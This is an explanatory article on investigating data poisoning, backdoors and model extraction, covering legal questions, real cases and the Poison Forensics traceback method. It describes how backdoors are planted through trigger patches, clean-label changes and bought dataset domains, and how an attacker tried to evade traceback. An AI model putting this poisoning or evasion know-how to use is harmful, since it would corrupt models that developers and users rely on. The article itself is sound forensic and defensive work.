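# Forensics for data poisoning and model extraction in machine learning

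## Poisoning, extraction and the records they leave

Machine-learning forensics is the investigation of incidents in which someone has tampered with a machine-learning system, copied it, or extracted private data from it. Investigators start with the visible damage and try to establish its cause, its extent and who was responsible. Baggili and Behzadan set out the field in 2019 and defined it as the investigation of "failures in AI enabled systems". In *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave behind, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) point out that this definition omits systems that play a part in a crime without failing. For example, a model can answer every question correctly while a competitor collects the answers in order to copy it.

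### How a model is trained and served

A model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, the developer's software runs an example through the function, measures the error between the actual and desired outputs (the "loss") and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. For an image classifier, an example is a picture with a label. For a language model, it is a stretch of text, and the desired output at each position is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The software repeats this step across the whole training set, and the developer then deploys only the weights. They contain no index of the examples that shaped them, so nobody can look up where a behaviour came from.

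A language model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens of training data, according to an estimate cited in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers collect this much text by scraping the web, then fine-tune the model on smaller sets that people have often written or rated by hand. An attacker can slip material in at either stage.

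After training, the developer may publish the model's weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program then sends a prompt over the network to a server, which runs the model and returns the answer, so the customer never receives the weights. One prompt and its answer make up an exchange.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might add photographs to the training set of a classifier meant to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs.

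The crudest method is label flipping, such as adding pictures of stop signs labelled "speed limit". A handful of these pictures may change the classifier's answer for one particular sign. To spoil the classifier as a whole, mislabelled pictures may have to make up a large share of the training set, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Anyone who looks at the pictures will see that the labels are wrong.

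In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters training examples but leaves their labels correct. One technique adjusts the pixels in photographs of speed-limit signs, too faintly for a person to notice, until the model's internal representation of them is close to its representation of one chosen stop sign. After training on these photographs, the model classifies that stop sign as a speed-limit sign. This approach is useful to attackers because they often can't control the labels. Malware classifiers are the standard example, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service but antivirus software assigns its label.

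A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker pastes a small white square into the corner of some stop-sign photographs and labels them "speed limit". The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but mistakes any with the square for speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the method with a similar patch in 2017. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase. Clean-label backdoors, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, typically need more poisoned examples.

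Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. A backdoor that someone has used should therefore have left planted examples in the training set and the triggering input in the running system's records. Backdoors are also hard to notice before they are used. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's accuracy, which developers monitor anyway. A backdoored model can pass its ordinary tests because the test data doesn't contain the trigger, so the first sign of a backdoor may well be a single strange output.

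Vassilev and colleagues regard poisoning as difficult to mount in the real world and list only a few documented cases. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, so that classifiers would mislabel it. All of these systems kept updating on new data after release, so the attackers could target a model they had already seen at work. These cases are therefore a poor guide to how often anyone has poisoned a large model trained on a scraped corpus.

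An attacker with enough access can also alter the weights or training code directly, which is called model poisoning. It helps to establish early in an investigation whether the attacker poisoned the data or the model, because after model poisoning the training set may contain no malicious examples.

### Model extraction and what it is not

Model extraction means copying what a model can do by querying it, without taking its weights. The attacker sends a large number of prompts to the API, stores the answers, and trains another model on the pairs of prompts and answers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) states that the attacker needs only the ability to send inputs and receive predictions.

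Vassilev and colleagues report a result by Jagielski and colleagues that exact extraction of a model is impossible, although an attacker can build a different model that performs similarly on the same task. An investigator who compares the two models' weights and finds no match has therefore learned very little about whether extraction took place. Companies that complain of extraction mostly mean the copying of a model's abilities. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as obtaining details of a model's architecture and weights through queries, and researchers have recovered one layer of some commercial language models that way.

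Language models are usually extracted by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls the model that produces the outputs the "teacher" and the model trained on them the "student", and notes that the student can learn from the teacher's answers, its reasoning, or its judgments about which answers are better. Distillation is a legitimate technique. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges while accusing three competitors of copying its model Claude through fraudulent accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, also calls distillation legitimate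 and useful.

Whether training a student model on another model's answers is illicit depends on permission, and the training computation is the same with or without a licence. API logs may show that someone harvested answers on a large scale, but to call it illicit, the investigator also needs the terms of service, any contract, and the identity of the account holder.

An intruder or employee who steals a model's weights makes an exact copy of the file and leaves the traces of an ordinary break-in: logins, file access and a large outbound transfer. Someone extracting a model instead queries it through the service's normal interface. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated their exchanges with the models to obtain reasoning that the service normally withholds. They did not break encryption or compromise a database.

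Training-data extraction sounds similar and is easy to confuse with all this. It means making a model output text or images from its training set. An attacker might type the opening words of a document about some person and let a language model complete it, sometimes with a real email address or telephone number. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) files this under model extraction, next to the theft of prompts. The two are better kept apart, because the injured party is different. Copying a model harms its developer. Training-data extraction is a breach of data, and it harms the people whose records come out, even if the attacker never builds a model at all. (A weaker breach, membership inference, tests only whether a given record was in the training set.)

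### The records and who holds them

Staeves and colleagues compiled their catalogue from 20 published descriptions of how organisations build AI systems, identifying what each step leaves behind. The table gives the records that matter most for poisoning, extraction and data leaks. It also includes the order of the training examples, which the catalogue does not list separately.

| Record | What an investigator can do with it | Who usually holds it |
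|---|---|---|
| Training corpus, raw and processed | Examine the examples themselves, before and after cleaning | Developer; sometimes a data supplier |
| List of web addresses for a corpus | Find where the examples came from | Anyone, if the dataset is public |
| Data-processing code | Establish which step altered or removed an example | Developer; labelling contractors |
| Checkpoints (saved intermediate models) | Date the first appearance of a behaviour | Developer |
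| Training settings and order of examples | Reconstruct what the model had seen by a given point | Developer |
| Final weights | Test the model directly, without limits on queries | Developer; anyone, if published |
| API logs: prompts, answers, timestamps | Look for harvesting or for a backdoor's trigger | Developer or cloud reseller |
| Account, payment and network metadata | Connect accounts with each other and with a person | Whoever sold the access |

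Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of links, and each developer downloads the contents. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy domains on such a list and replace what is on the pages. An investigator who follows the same links a year later may download different data from what the model trained on, because the attacker has removed the malicious content or the site has changed for other reasons. If the publisher also provided cryptographic hashes, the investigator can use them to check whether a surviving copy matches the original. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes.

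Checkpoints and the order of examples are most useful together. If a trigger has no effect on the checkpoint saved at step 30,000 and works on the one saved at step 40,000, the examples that the model processed in between are the obvious place to start looking. Without the order, the same two checkpoints date the change but do not say which examples to search. (Even with it the bracket is rough, since earlier examples may have contributed.)

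Extraction logs tend to be split among several organizations. Anthropic reports that the networks it investigated spread their traffic over its own API and third-party cloud platforms. Some intermediaries pool requests from many customers, and the joint advisory says that these aggregators automatically obscure user metadata. The traffic may also look harmless in any one account. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) considers an adversary with hundreds of accounts, each made to behave like an ordinary customer. An investigator therefore has to combine logs from many accounts, and quite possibly from more than one company, to see a campaign (extraction traffic run by one operator).

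Who holds a record also determines which jurisdiction and legal process apply, as Staeves and colleagues stress, and therefore whether an investigator can get it. A developer whose model someone has poisoned can hold nearly all the records in the table. In an extraction case, the victim has the API logs, while the suspect has the student model's weights and training data. A person whose private records appear in a model's answers usually has only a few saved exchanges and whatever further queries the API allows. Sometimes the only evidence an investigator can get is a hosting company's billing and usage logs.

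The catalogue may not be complete for these purposes. It was tested on one real case, the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a 2018 crash involving an Uber test vehicle. All 30 AI-related items in the public files fit the catalogue, but they were mostly company policies, documentation and sensor data. None came from data acquisition, data preparation or model training, the stages where poisoning leaves traces.

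### Why most flags can be wrong

Tests for poisoned examples or suspicious accounts often give each item a score, and the investigator flags every item above some threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of malicious items that the test flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. A lower threshold catches more malicious items but also causes more false alarms.

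Neither rate tells the investigator how far to trust a flag. For that one needs the precision, the share of flagged items that are guilty, and precision depends on a further quantity, the base rate: the share of guilty items in the whole collection before any testing. Writing b for the base rate,

precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

The numerator is the fraction of all items that are both guilty and flagged. The denominator is that fraction plus the fraction of all items that are innocent but flagged.

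If 100 items in a collection of 1,000,000 are guilty, b is 0.0001. A test with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% catches 90 of the guilty items, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flagged items are guilty, so the precision is about 8%.

By the same formula, for even half of the flags to be right at this base rate and TPR, the FPR would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.009%, or one innocent item in 11,000. It would be easier to run a second test on the flagged items alone. If that test had the same two rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would keep 81 of the 90 guilty items and about one of the 1,000 innocent ones, for a precision of nearly 99%. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because a customer who innocently sends thousands of near-identical prompts may look suspicious on both volume and repetition.

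## What an investigation has to establish

An investigator looking into a poisoned or copied model must establish five things: that an attack took place, what caused the behaviour somebody noticed, how far the attack reached, who carried it out, and what harm followed. Each needs its own evidence, but it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. For example, an investigator can find malicious examples in a training corpus without showing that they caused a failure, or find a million suspicious exchanges in the API logs without showing that anybody trained a model on the answers.

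### Whether there was an attack

For poisoning, the investigator has to show that someone placed or altered training examples on purpose. Wrong labels alone do not prove intent. If annotators at a labelling contractor misread their instructions and label every stop sign that has a sticker on it as "speed limit", the resulting model will behave as if an attacker had planted a backdoor with the sticker as its trigger. The investigator cannot distinguish the mistake from an attack by testing the model, because the same training run on the same examples produces the same weights whatever the annotators intended.

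Any evidence that distinguishes deliberate poisoning from an honest misunderstanding will be in the records around the data. If annotators misunderstood the labelling instructions, the error should appear in the work of everyone who received them, and probably in other batches too. If one account produced all the bad labels, or someone changed them after the quality check, that suggests intent but doesn't prove it, since one annotator can misunderstand alone. For text scraped from the web, comparable evidence would be a domain that changed hands shortly before the crawl and began to serve different pages.

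Extraction is an attack when someone collects a model's answers to copy the model without permission. A high volume of prompts is weak evidence of this on its own, because legitimate customers can produce similar traffic. For example, a company processing ten years of customer-support tickets might run a script around the clock that sends hundreds of thousands of near-identical prompts. The developer can ask the customer what the prompts are for and check the reply, since a company that does process support tickets can show the tickets and a product that uses the model's answers. Prompts that try to obtain reasoning the service withholds are harder to explain as legitimate use.

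### What caused the behaviour

Suppose an attacker planted 300 examples in a web crawl, but the developer's filtering software deleted all of them before training. The examples would still be in the raw corpus, but the model never trained on them, so if it misbehaves, something else is responsible. An investigator who searched only the raw corpus would wrongly blame the planted examples. To avoid this mistake, the investigator needs the processed corpus and, ideally, a log of which examples the training run read. The search also has to cover near-copies, because the filter may have missed a few.

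Examples that did reach the model may still have had no effect. The most direct test is to retrain the model without them, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour goes away. Training involves random choices, so a single pair of runs can mislead, and the investigator should repeat both versions several times. That is practical for a small classifier. For a large language model it usually costs too much, so investigators use traceback methods that estimate the result. In the sticker case, retraining without the mislabelled pictures would remove the errors and prove that the pictures caused them, but it would not show whether anybody had intended this.

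In an extraction case, the investigator usually has to explain why a competitor's model resembles the victim's. API logs can show that the competitor had the opportunity to copy the victim's model. But the competitor may have collected the model's answers only to compare products, or may have started a copying project and abandoned it halfway. The resemblance may also come from public text that both developers scraped, possibly including answers from the victim's model that other users had posted online. The best proof would be finding the collected answers in the competitor's training data, but the competitor holds that data. Without access to it, the investigator has to test the competitor's model itself.

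### How far it reached

The reach of a poisoning includes the planted examples, every model trained on them, and every time the planted behaviour appeared in use. Finding one batch of planted examples gives only a minimum count, because a search based on known examples tends to find others that look like them and may miss ones that look different. Other developers may have used the same dataset, and the victim may have fine-tuned the poisoned model into several products. Someone has to test each of these models separately, since later training may have removed the behaviour. If the trigger is known, the investigator can search stored prompts for it and count how often anyone used it.

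For extraction, reach means the number of exchanges, the period they cover and the abilities the operator targeted. Relays make this hard to measure because they pool many customers' requests under their own accounts. Suppose a relay forwards a million exchanges in a month, of which 200,000 come from one customer harvesting answers and the rest from people drafting emails and fixing code. An investigator who attributes all the traffic to the attacker will count five times as many exchanges as the campaign contained. One who dismisses the account because most of its traffic looks ordinary will miss the campaign.

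So the investigator has to classify each exchange individually, with the risk of mistaking ordinary use for extraction. Even a perfect classification could undercount the extracted data, because the relay's operator may be saving every answer and selling the collection for training. In that case, all million exchanges count as extraction, including those of people who were drafting emails and didn't know the answers were being collected.

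### Who did it

Records usually lead first to an account. Linking the account to a person takes further evidence, since someone may have stolen the password or paid under a false name. Linking that person to an employer or a government takes still more. If the harvester used a relay, the account is in the reseller's name and the harvester is one of the reseller's customers.

The US prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that proving one of the last two steps may not prove the other. Ding copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and training systems, and his seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stand. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that the judge set aside the charges of economic espionage because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese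 government.

Investigators may have to prove intent separately even when nobody disputes who was responsible. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes a Beijing case in which an engineer logged in with his own old password and ran a command that erased 89 terabytes of a company's AI training material and models. He claimed he thought the data was useless. Prosecutors cited his messages to an outsider, whom he had promised free use of the company's computers, and argued that he deleted the files to make room for the outsider's model. The surviving training data could not have shown that motive. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months.

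### What harm followed

If nobody triggered a backdoor, the victim may only have to find it and retrain the model, but if someone used it to get malware past a scanner, the damage includes whatever the malware did. The investigator therefore needs records of the model's wrong decisions and of what people did as a result.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of harm in an extraction case. A student model trained on ten million answers might be too weak to sell, while a small set of well-chosen answers might give a competitor the one ability it lacked. A developer that claims lost sales has to show that the student model reached the market and drew customers who would otherwise have paid for the original.

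### The ByteDance intern

Chinese media have commonly called a 2024 case at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, a "poisoning". ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to BBC News' *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* (2024). The company said that its commercial operations, including its large language models, were unaffected, and denied reports of more than $10 million in damage. Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reports that the company then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

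The trial court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan tort claim (a claim for wrongful damage) and its demand for an apology, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026.

ByteDance alleged that Tian had written and altered code to disrupt training jobs, which is sabotage of a computing process. Data poisoning works through a training run that finishes and produces a faulty model, whereas a job that crashes or never converges may produce no usable model. An investigator of sabotage looks at logins, software libraries and process records on the training machines, because the training corpus may contain no evidence.

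Tian makes the same distinction in his own defence. In a podcast interview that Yang (2026) quotes at length in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, he denied poisoning anything and said he had used a program written with GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs, by hand, about five times in ten days. Former colleagues replied with a document alleging that he had disrupted two projects over about four months. One of their allegations, relayed in Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), is that he corrupted stored text data on which an image model was training. This comes close to poisoning, but even on their account the model failed to learn and had no particular behaviour planted in it. The document is one side's version, and Tian had not answered it in public by mid-October 2026.

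Both sides agree that Tian interfered with other people's work, so there is little doubt about the attack or who carried it out. The colleagues say that login records and code in his personal directory also implicate him. The two sides disagree about which failures he caused and how far the damage spread. Training on hundreds of processors fails for many innocent reasons, and iFeng reports that the team could not easily tell hardware faults from faults in the data or code. To attribute four months of failures to one person, an investigator would have to match each failed run with an alteration that was active on that machine at the time. The amount of harm is also unsettled. Tian says that the 500,000 yuan equals his wages as an intern plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, and if he is right, the sum does not include the value of the lost computing time.

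### When a company must report a breach of personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an incident involves information about identifiable people. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security" that accidentally or unlawfully leads to the destruction, loss, or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to it. Copying a model through its API is therefore not a personal data breach in itself, but it can become one if the answers contain people's details. The law firm Shoosmiths says in *AI, data and breaches* that poisoning can also qualify. "Alteration" would cover an intruder changing patient records in a training set, but it is harder to apply to someone who plants a false article on their own website and waits for a crawler to collect it.

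Under Article 33, the organisation responsible for the data (the "controller") must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Awareness begins, under the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification* (2023), once the controller is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the EU's national regulators.)

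The notice has to describe the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken. Where possible, it also gives the approximate numbers of people and records affected. These can differ a good deal, because one person may appear in forty records or one leaked document may name two hundred people. The controller can supply details in stages and does not have to name a culprit.

When a model leaks personal details, even a rough count of the people affected is difficult. The investigator can count the people whose details appear in the stored answers, but this leaves out others whose details the model could have produced if asked. Their number has to be measured separately.

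These rules may loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only of breaches likely to result in a high risk (LexBlog, 2025). In the summer of 2026 the European Parliament still listed the proposal as awaiting a committee decision, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

### Whether leakage through a model is a breach

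If a chatbot answers a user's odd question with a stranger's home address that it memorised in training, whether the developer must notify anyone depends partly on whether the model contained the address. The data-protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark have taken the view that it did not contain the address, because training turns text into abstract probability weights, as PPC Land's *Study large language models qualify as personal data* reports. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that a model that has memorised personal data is itself personal data, regardless of the information's format.

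Regulators have since moved towards deciding this separately for each model, following the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), published in January by the French regulator CNIL, applies the GDPR to a model if someone could extract personal data from it by means reasonably likely to be used. The Hamburg argument is weaker than it looks in any case, because the address is personal data once it appears on a stranger's screen, regardless of how the weights encoded it.

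The better argument against notification is that there was no "breach of security". The person typed a question into a public service and the service answered it. Nobody stole a password or bypassed a control. On this reading, the developer may have processed personal data unlawfully, but that is a separate wrong. If every unlawful disclosure counted as a breach of security, the phrase would add nothing to the definition.

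On the other side, Article 4(12) expressly includes accidents, and Article 32 requires controllers to protect data with appropriate measures. For years, researchers have published methods for extracting training data from language models, so a developer that releases a model without testing for extraction has arguably failed at security, much like a company that leaves a database open to anyone with the link.

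The case for notification is strongest when someone defeats a safeguard the developer relied on. CNIL accepts that if a provider builds a model containing personal data into a system with robust protection against extraction, use of that system can in some cases fall outside the scope of the GDPR. If an attacker then gets past the protection, it is hard to call that anything but a breach of security. CNIL has left the detailed obligations for such models to a later publication.

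Even then, a developer may not have to give notice under the risk test. If the model repeated a company director's published office number, the risk to her is slight. The risk is greater if it repeated a home address that she had removed from the web. The proposed high-risk threshold would make that distinction more important.

The Italian regulator's 2023 complaint against OpenAI does not settle the question, although it concerned ChatGPT and included a failure to notify under Article 33. GDPRLocal's *AI Data Breach Risks, Cases, and Prevention* recounts that a bug in an open-source library had shown some users the titles of other people's chats and some subscribers' payment details. The model had not memorised any of the exposed data.

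### Trade secrets and contracts

A developer whose model someone has copied might sue in the United States under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The developer would have to show that the information has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means, that the developer took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that the defendant misappropriated it. Misappropriation includes acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was acquired by improper means, as well as disclosing or using it without consent. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.

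In the Ding case the secrets were confidential files. Model outputs fit the statute less easily, since the developer sells them to anyone with an account. The developer would have a stronger claim over something customers do not receive, such as the weights or the reasoning that the service withholds. The Act also provides that reverse engineering is not an improper means, and a defendant will argue that studying a model through its answers is reverse engineering. Misrepresentation is improper, however, so evidence of false names or fraudulent accounts helps the developer's case. There is also some authority that taking enough public answers can amount to taking the secret behind them. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that scraping insurance quotes in bulk from a public website could misappropriate the underlying database, even though anyone could look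 up a single quote.

A contract claim is simpler. In most states the developer must prove that a valid contract existed, that the developer kept its side of it, that the defendant broke a term, and that the breach caused damage. The API logs may be enough to prove a breach if the contract bans automated harvesting, but a ban on training competing models requires evidence that someone trained one. The weak point is often the identity of the other party, because a harvester who bought access through a relay may never have accepted the developer's terms, and the relay that accepted them may be a shell company with no assets.

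The claims also differ in how many of the five findings they require. A trade-secret claim based on improper acquisition can succeed without proof that the defendant trained a model, provided the answers revealed a secret. The size of the award will still depend on what happened afterwards, because a court can base it on the developer's losses and the defendant's gains, or on a reasonable royalty.

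## Tracing a bad output to the training examples that caused it

An investigator can try to trace a single bad output, such as a stop sign classified as a speed-limit sign, to the training examples that caused it. A set of examples is responsible if a model trained without them would have produced a different output. This counterfactual definition resembles the legal test of whether a loss would have happened but for the defendant's act. As with any retraining test, the comparison requires several training runs with the set and several without it.

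### Why removing one example at a time fails

The simplest way to apply the definition is to leave out one example, retrain, and see whether the output changes, but this can miss every poisoned example if the attacker planted more than the attack needs. Suppose an attacker planted 500 poisoned examples and the model needs any 250 of them to produce the bad output. Removing any one leaves 499, so the retrained model still produces the bad output and the removed example scores zero, as a clean example would. The bad output stops only when the investigator has removed 251 poisoned examples, leaving 249.

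Trying out larger sets is infeasible without some guide to which examples belong together, because a training set of 50,000 examples contains about 10^684 different sets of 251.

Real poisoning rarely has such a sharp threshold. The model's confidence in the wrong answer usually declines gradually as poisoned examples are removed, so removing one has a tiny effect that random variation between training runs can easily hide. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) describe poisoning as a group effect because the attack needs a critical mass of examples, each of which contributes only a little and in a way that is hard to measure.

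### The influence function

Leaving out each of 50,000 training examples in turn would require 50,000 retraining runs. An influence function estimates the result of each run from the trained model, without retraining. Koh and Liang applied the idea to modern machine learning in 2017. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) sets out the resulting formula and its assumptions.

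The derivation uses the gradient and the Hessian of a loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. The Hessian, written H, is a square table showing how each slope changes as each weight changes, so it describes the curvature of the loss.

1. Training minimises the average loss over n examples. At the minimum, the average gradient is zero, because the examples' separate gradients cancel out.
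2. Leave out one example, whose gradient is g. The cancellation is now incomplete, and the rest of the sum comes to −g/n.
3. The weights must shift by some amount Δ to bring the gradient back to zero. A small shift Δ changes the gradient by HΔ, so HΔ = g/n, and therefore Δ = (1/n) H⁻¹g.
4. Let a be the gradient of the loss on the bad output, measured against the wrong label that the model gave. The shift changes this loss by approximately aᵀΔ, the sum of each slope times the shift in its weight.

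Putting the last two steps together gives

influence ≈ (1/n) · aᵀ H⁻¹ g

A positive number means the loss on the wrong answer would have been higher without the example, so the example made the model more likely to give that answer.

A model with a single weight shows how close the estimate can be. Suppose the weight is trained to fit 100 numbers, with half the squared distance as the loss. The best weight is then their average, and H is 1. If 99 of the numbers are 0 and one is 10, the weight is 0.1. The gradient for the 10 is 0.1 − 10 = −9.9, so the formula predicts that leaving it out would change the weight by −0.099, while the true change is −0.1.

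Deep networks break the assumptions behind steps 1 and 3. Koh and Liang assumed that the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. A deep network's loss has many low points and is flat or curves downwards in some directions, so H may have no inverse and retraining may produce very different weights. Koh and Liang also assumed that training had reached the minimum, but in practice developers stop before the average gradient is close to zero. H also has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so software has to approximate the calculation.

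The formula would have another weakness even if these assumptions held, because it estimates the effect of removing one example at a time. Summing the estimates for 500 examples gives the effect of removing them all only if the effects are additive. In the masking example, each of the 500 effects is zero, so their sum is zero, but removing all 500 examples together does have an effect.

Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on a backdoored classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. Precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million pictures, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

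### Poison Forensics

Shan and colleagues presented a method at the USENIX Security conference in 2022 that tests large groups of training examples instead of scoring each example individually. It checks whether the model's mistake depended on a group and, if not, removes that group from the search. The investigator has to supply the model, the whole training set, the training code, the exact input that the model misclassified, and the wrong label. The method does not require knowing the type of poisoning, but it assumes that the attacker controlled at most half the training data.

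1. **Cluster the examples.** For each example, the software computes the gradient that would push the model towards "no knowledge" of it, meaning an equal probability for every class. This approximates how the weights would change if the model forgot the example. To save time the software uses only the weights of the final layer, and for the largest models a random 1% of those. It then divides the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
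2. **Unlearn one cluster.** Retraining without the cluster would be slow, so the software fine-tunes a copy of the model to give equal probabilities on everything in the cluster while keeping its original answers on the rest of the data. (The unlearning is only a test here. As a way of repairing a poisoned model it has failures of its own.)
3. **Check the mistake.** If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, the cluster is innocent and the software prunes it.
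4. **Repeat.** The software divides what is left into two new clusters and tests those. When it can't prune anything further, it reports the remaining examples as the poison.

Removing innocent examples tends to make the model more confident in its mistake, because poisoned examples then make up a larger share of the data. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor experiment, the average loss on the misclassified picture was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the wrong label. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (a probability of about 98%), while unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1%).

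Unlearning a whole cluster avoids the masking problem by removing all the poison at once, but only if all the poisoned examples are in that cluster. If the 500 poisoned examples were split evenly between two clusters, unlearning either cluster would leave 250, enough to cause the mistake, and the test could wrongly classify a poisoned cluster as clean.

The clustering was good enough in the experiments. Shan and colleagues traced 1,000 misclassifications for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. BadNets pastes a yellow square onto pictures, Trojan uses a computer-optimised patch, and the physical backdoor uses real eyeglasses as the trigger. The other attacks are clean-label. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew make faint changes to training pictures so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture, while the malware attack makes the model classify malicious programs with a certain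 pattern of features as harmless.

| Attack and dataset | Training examples | Share poisoned | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan, VGGFace | 2,622,000 | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical backdoor, Wenger Face | 762 | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
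| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor, EMBER | 600,000 | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

These times are for a machine with one graphics processor. Spreading the VGGFace search over five machines cut its time from 209 minutes to about 50.

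The Bullseye Polytope result on CIFAR-10 is the most impressive, because only five of the 50,000 pictures (0.01%) were poisoned. At the same base rate in the earlier calculation, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% had a precision of about 8%. The precision here was 98.4%, which works out to about one innocent picture flagged per ten investigations. The clusters were harder to separate than in the backdoor attacks, and the search took about eleven rounds instead of three.

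The method missed some poisoned examples that had hardly contributed to the attack. With the eyeglasses trigger, it missed about 3% of the poisoned photographs. When Shan and colleagues removed those photographs and ran the attack again, its success rate fell by 0.08% on average, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned photographs at random. The missed photographs therefore matter little for explaining the misclassification, but they could matter a good deal for finding everyone involved, because a supplier whose poison didn't work would escape notice.

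Existing defences against poisoning were poor substitutes for tracing. Shan and colleagues adapted one that looks for anomalies in the model's internal representations and another that tries to reconstruct the trigger. Both had a precision above 90% on the digital triggers, but on the eyeglasses trigger the first had a precision of 43% and the second found nothing.

#### Attempts to evade it

Shan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the training data and the traceback method in full and could alter each input value by up to 10%. The attacker first tried to disguise the poison by moving its gradients closer to those of innocent examples. On VGGFace, this cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28%, while the traceback's precision fell only to 95.9%. Any further disguise made the attack fail. Next, the attacker added 10,000 innocent "helper" pictures to fill the gap between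 the clusters. The attack then succeeded 21% of the time, and precision was still 94.1%.

The attacker tried to exploit the masking problem directly by splitting the poison into two distant groups, but this failed because examples with the same trigger and the same wrong label kept clustering together. Putting two different triggers in one input also failed, for a similar reason. Even when the attacker poisoned half of the training set, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

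So evasion damaged the attack more than the traceback, at least in these trials. But the people who built the tool also designed the attacks on it, and other researchers have since found weaknesses in it. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) point out in *UTrace* that the approximate unlearning in step 2 differs significantly from retraining without the cluster, and that an attacker can exploit the difference.

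An investigator may not know at first whether poisoning caused a mistake. It could be an ordinary error, or an evasion attack, in which someone alters an input to fool a model whose training data was clean. Shan and colleagues expected that in either case, unlearning either cluster would disturb the mistake, so the first round would prune nothing. For each of their five datasets, they tested 100 inputs from each of four evasion methods and 100 ordinary errors. The tool attributed none of them to poisoning.

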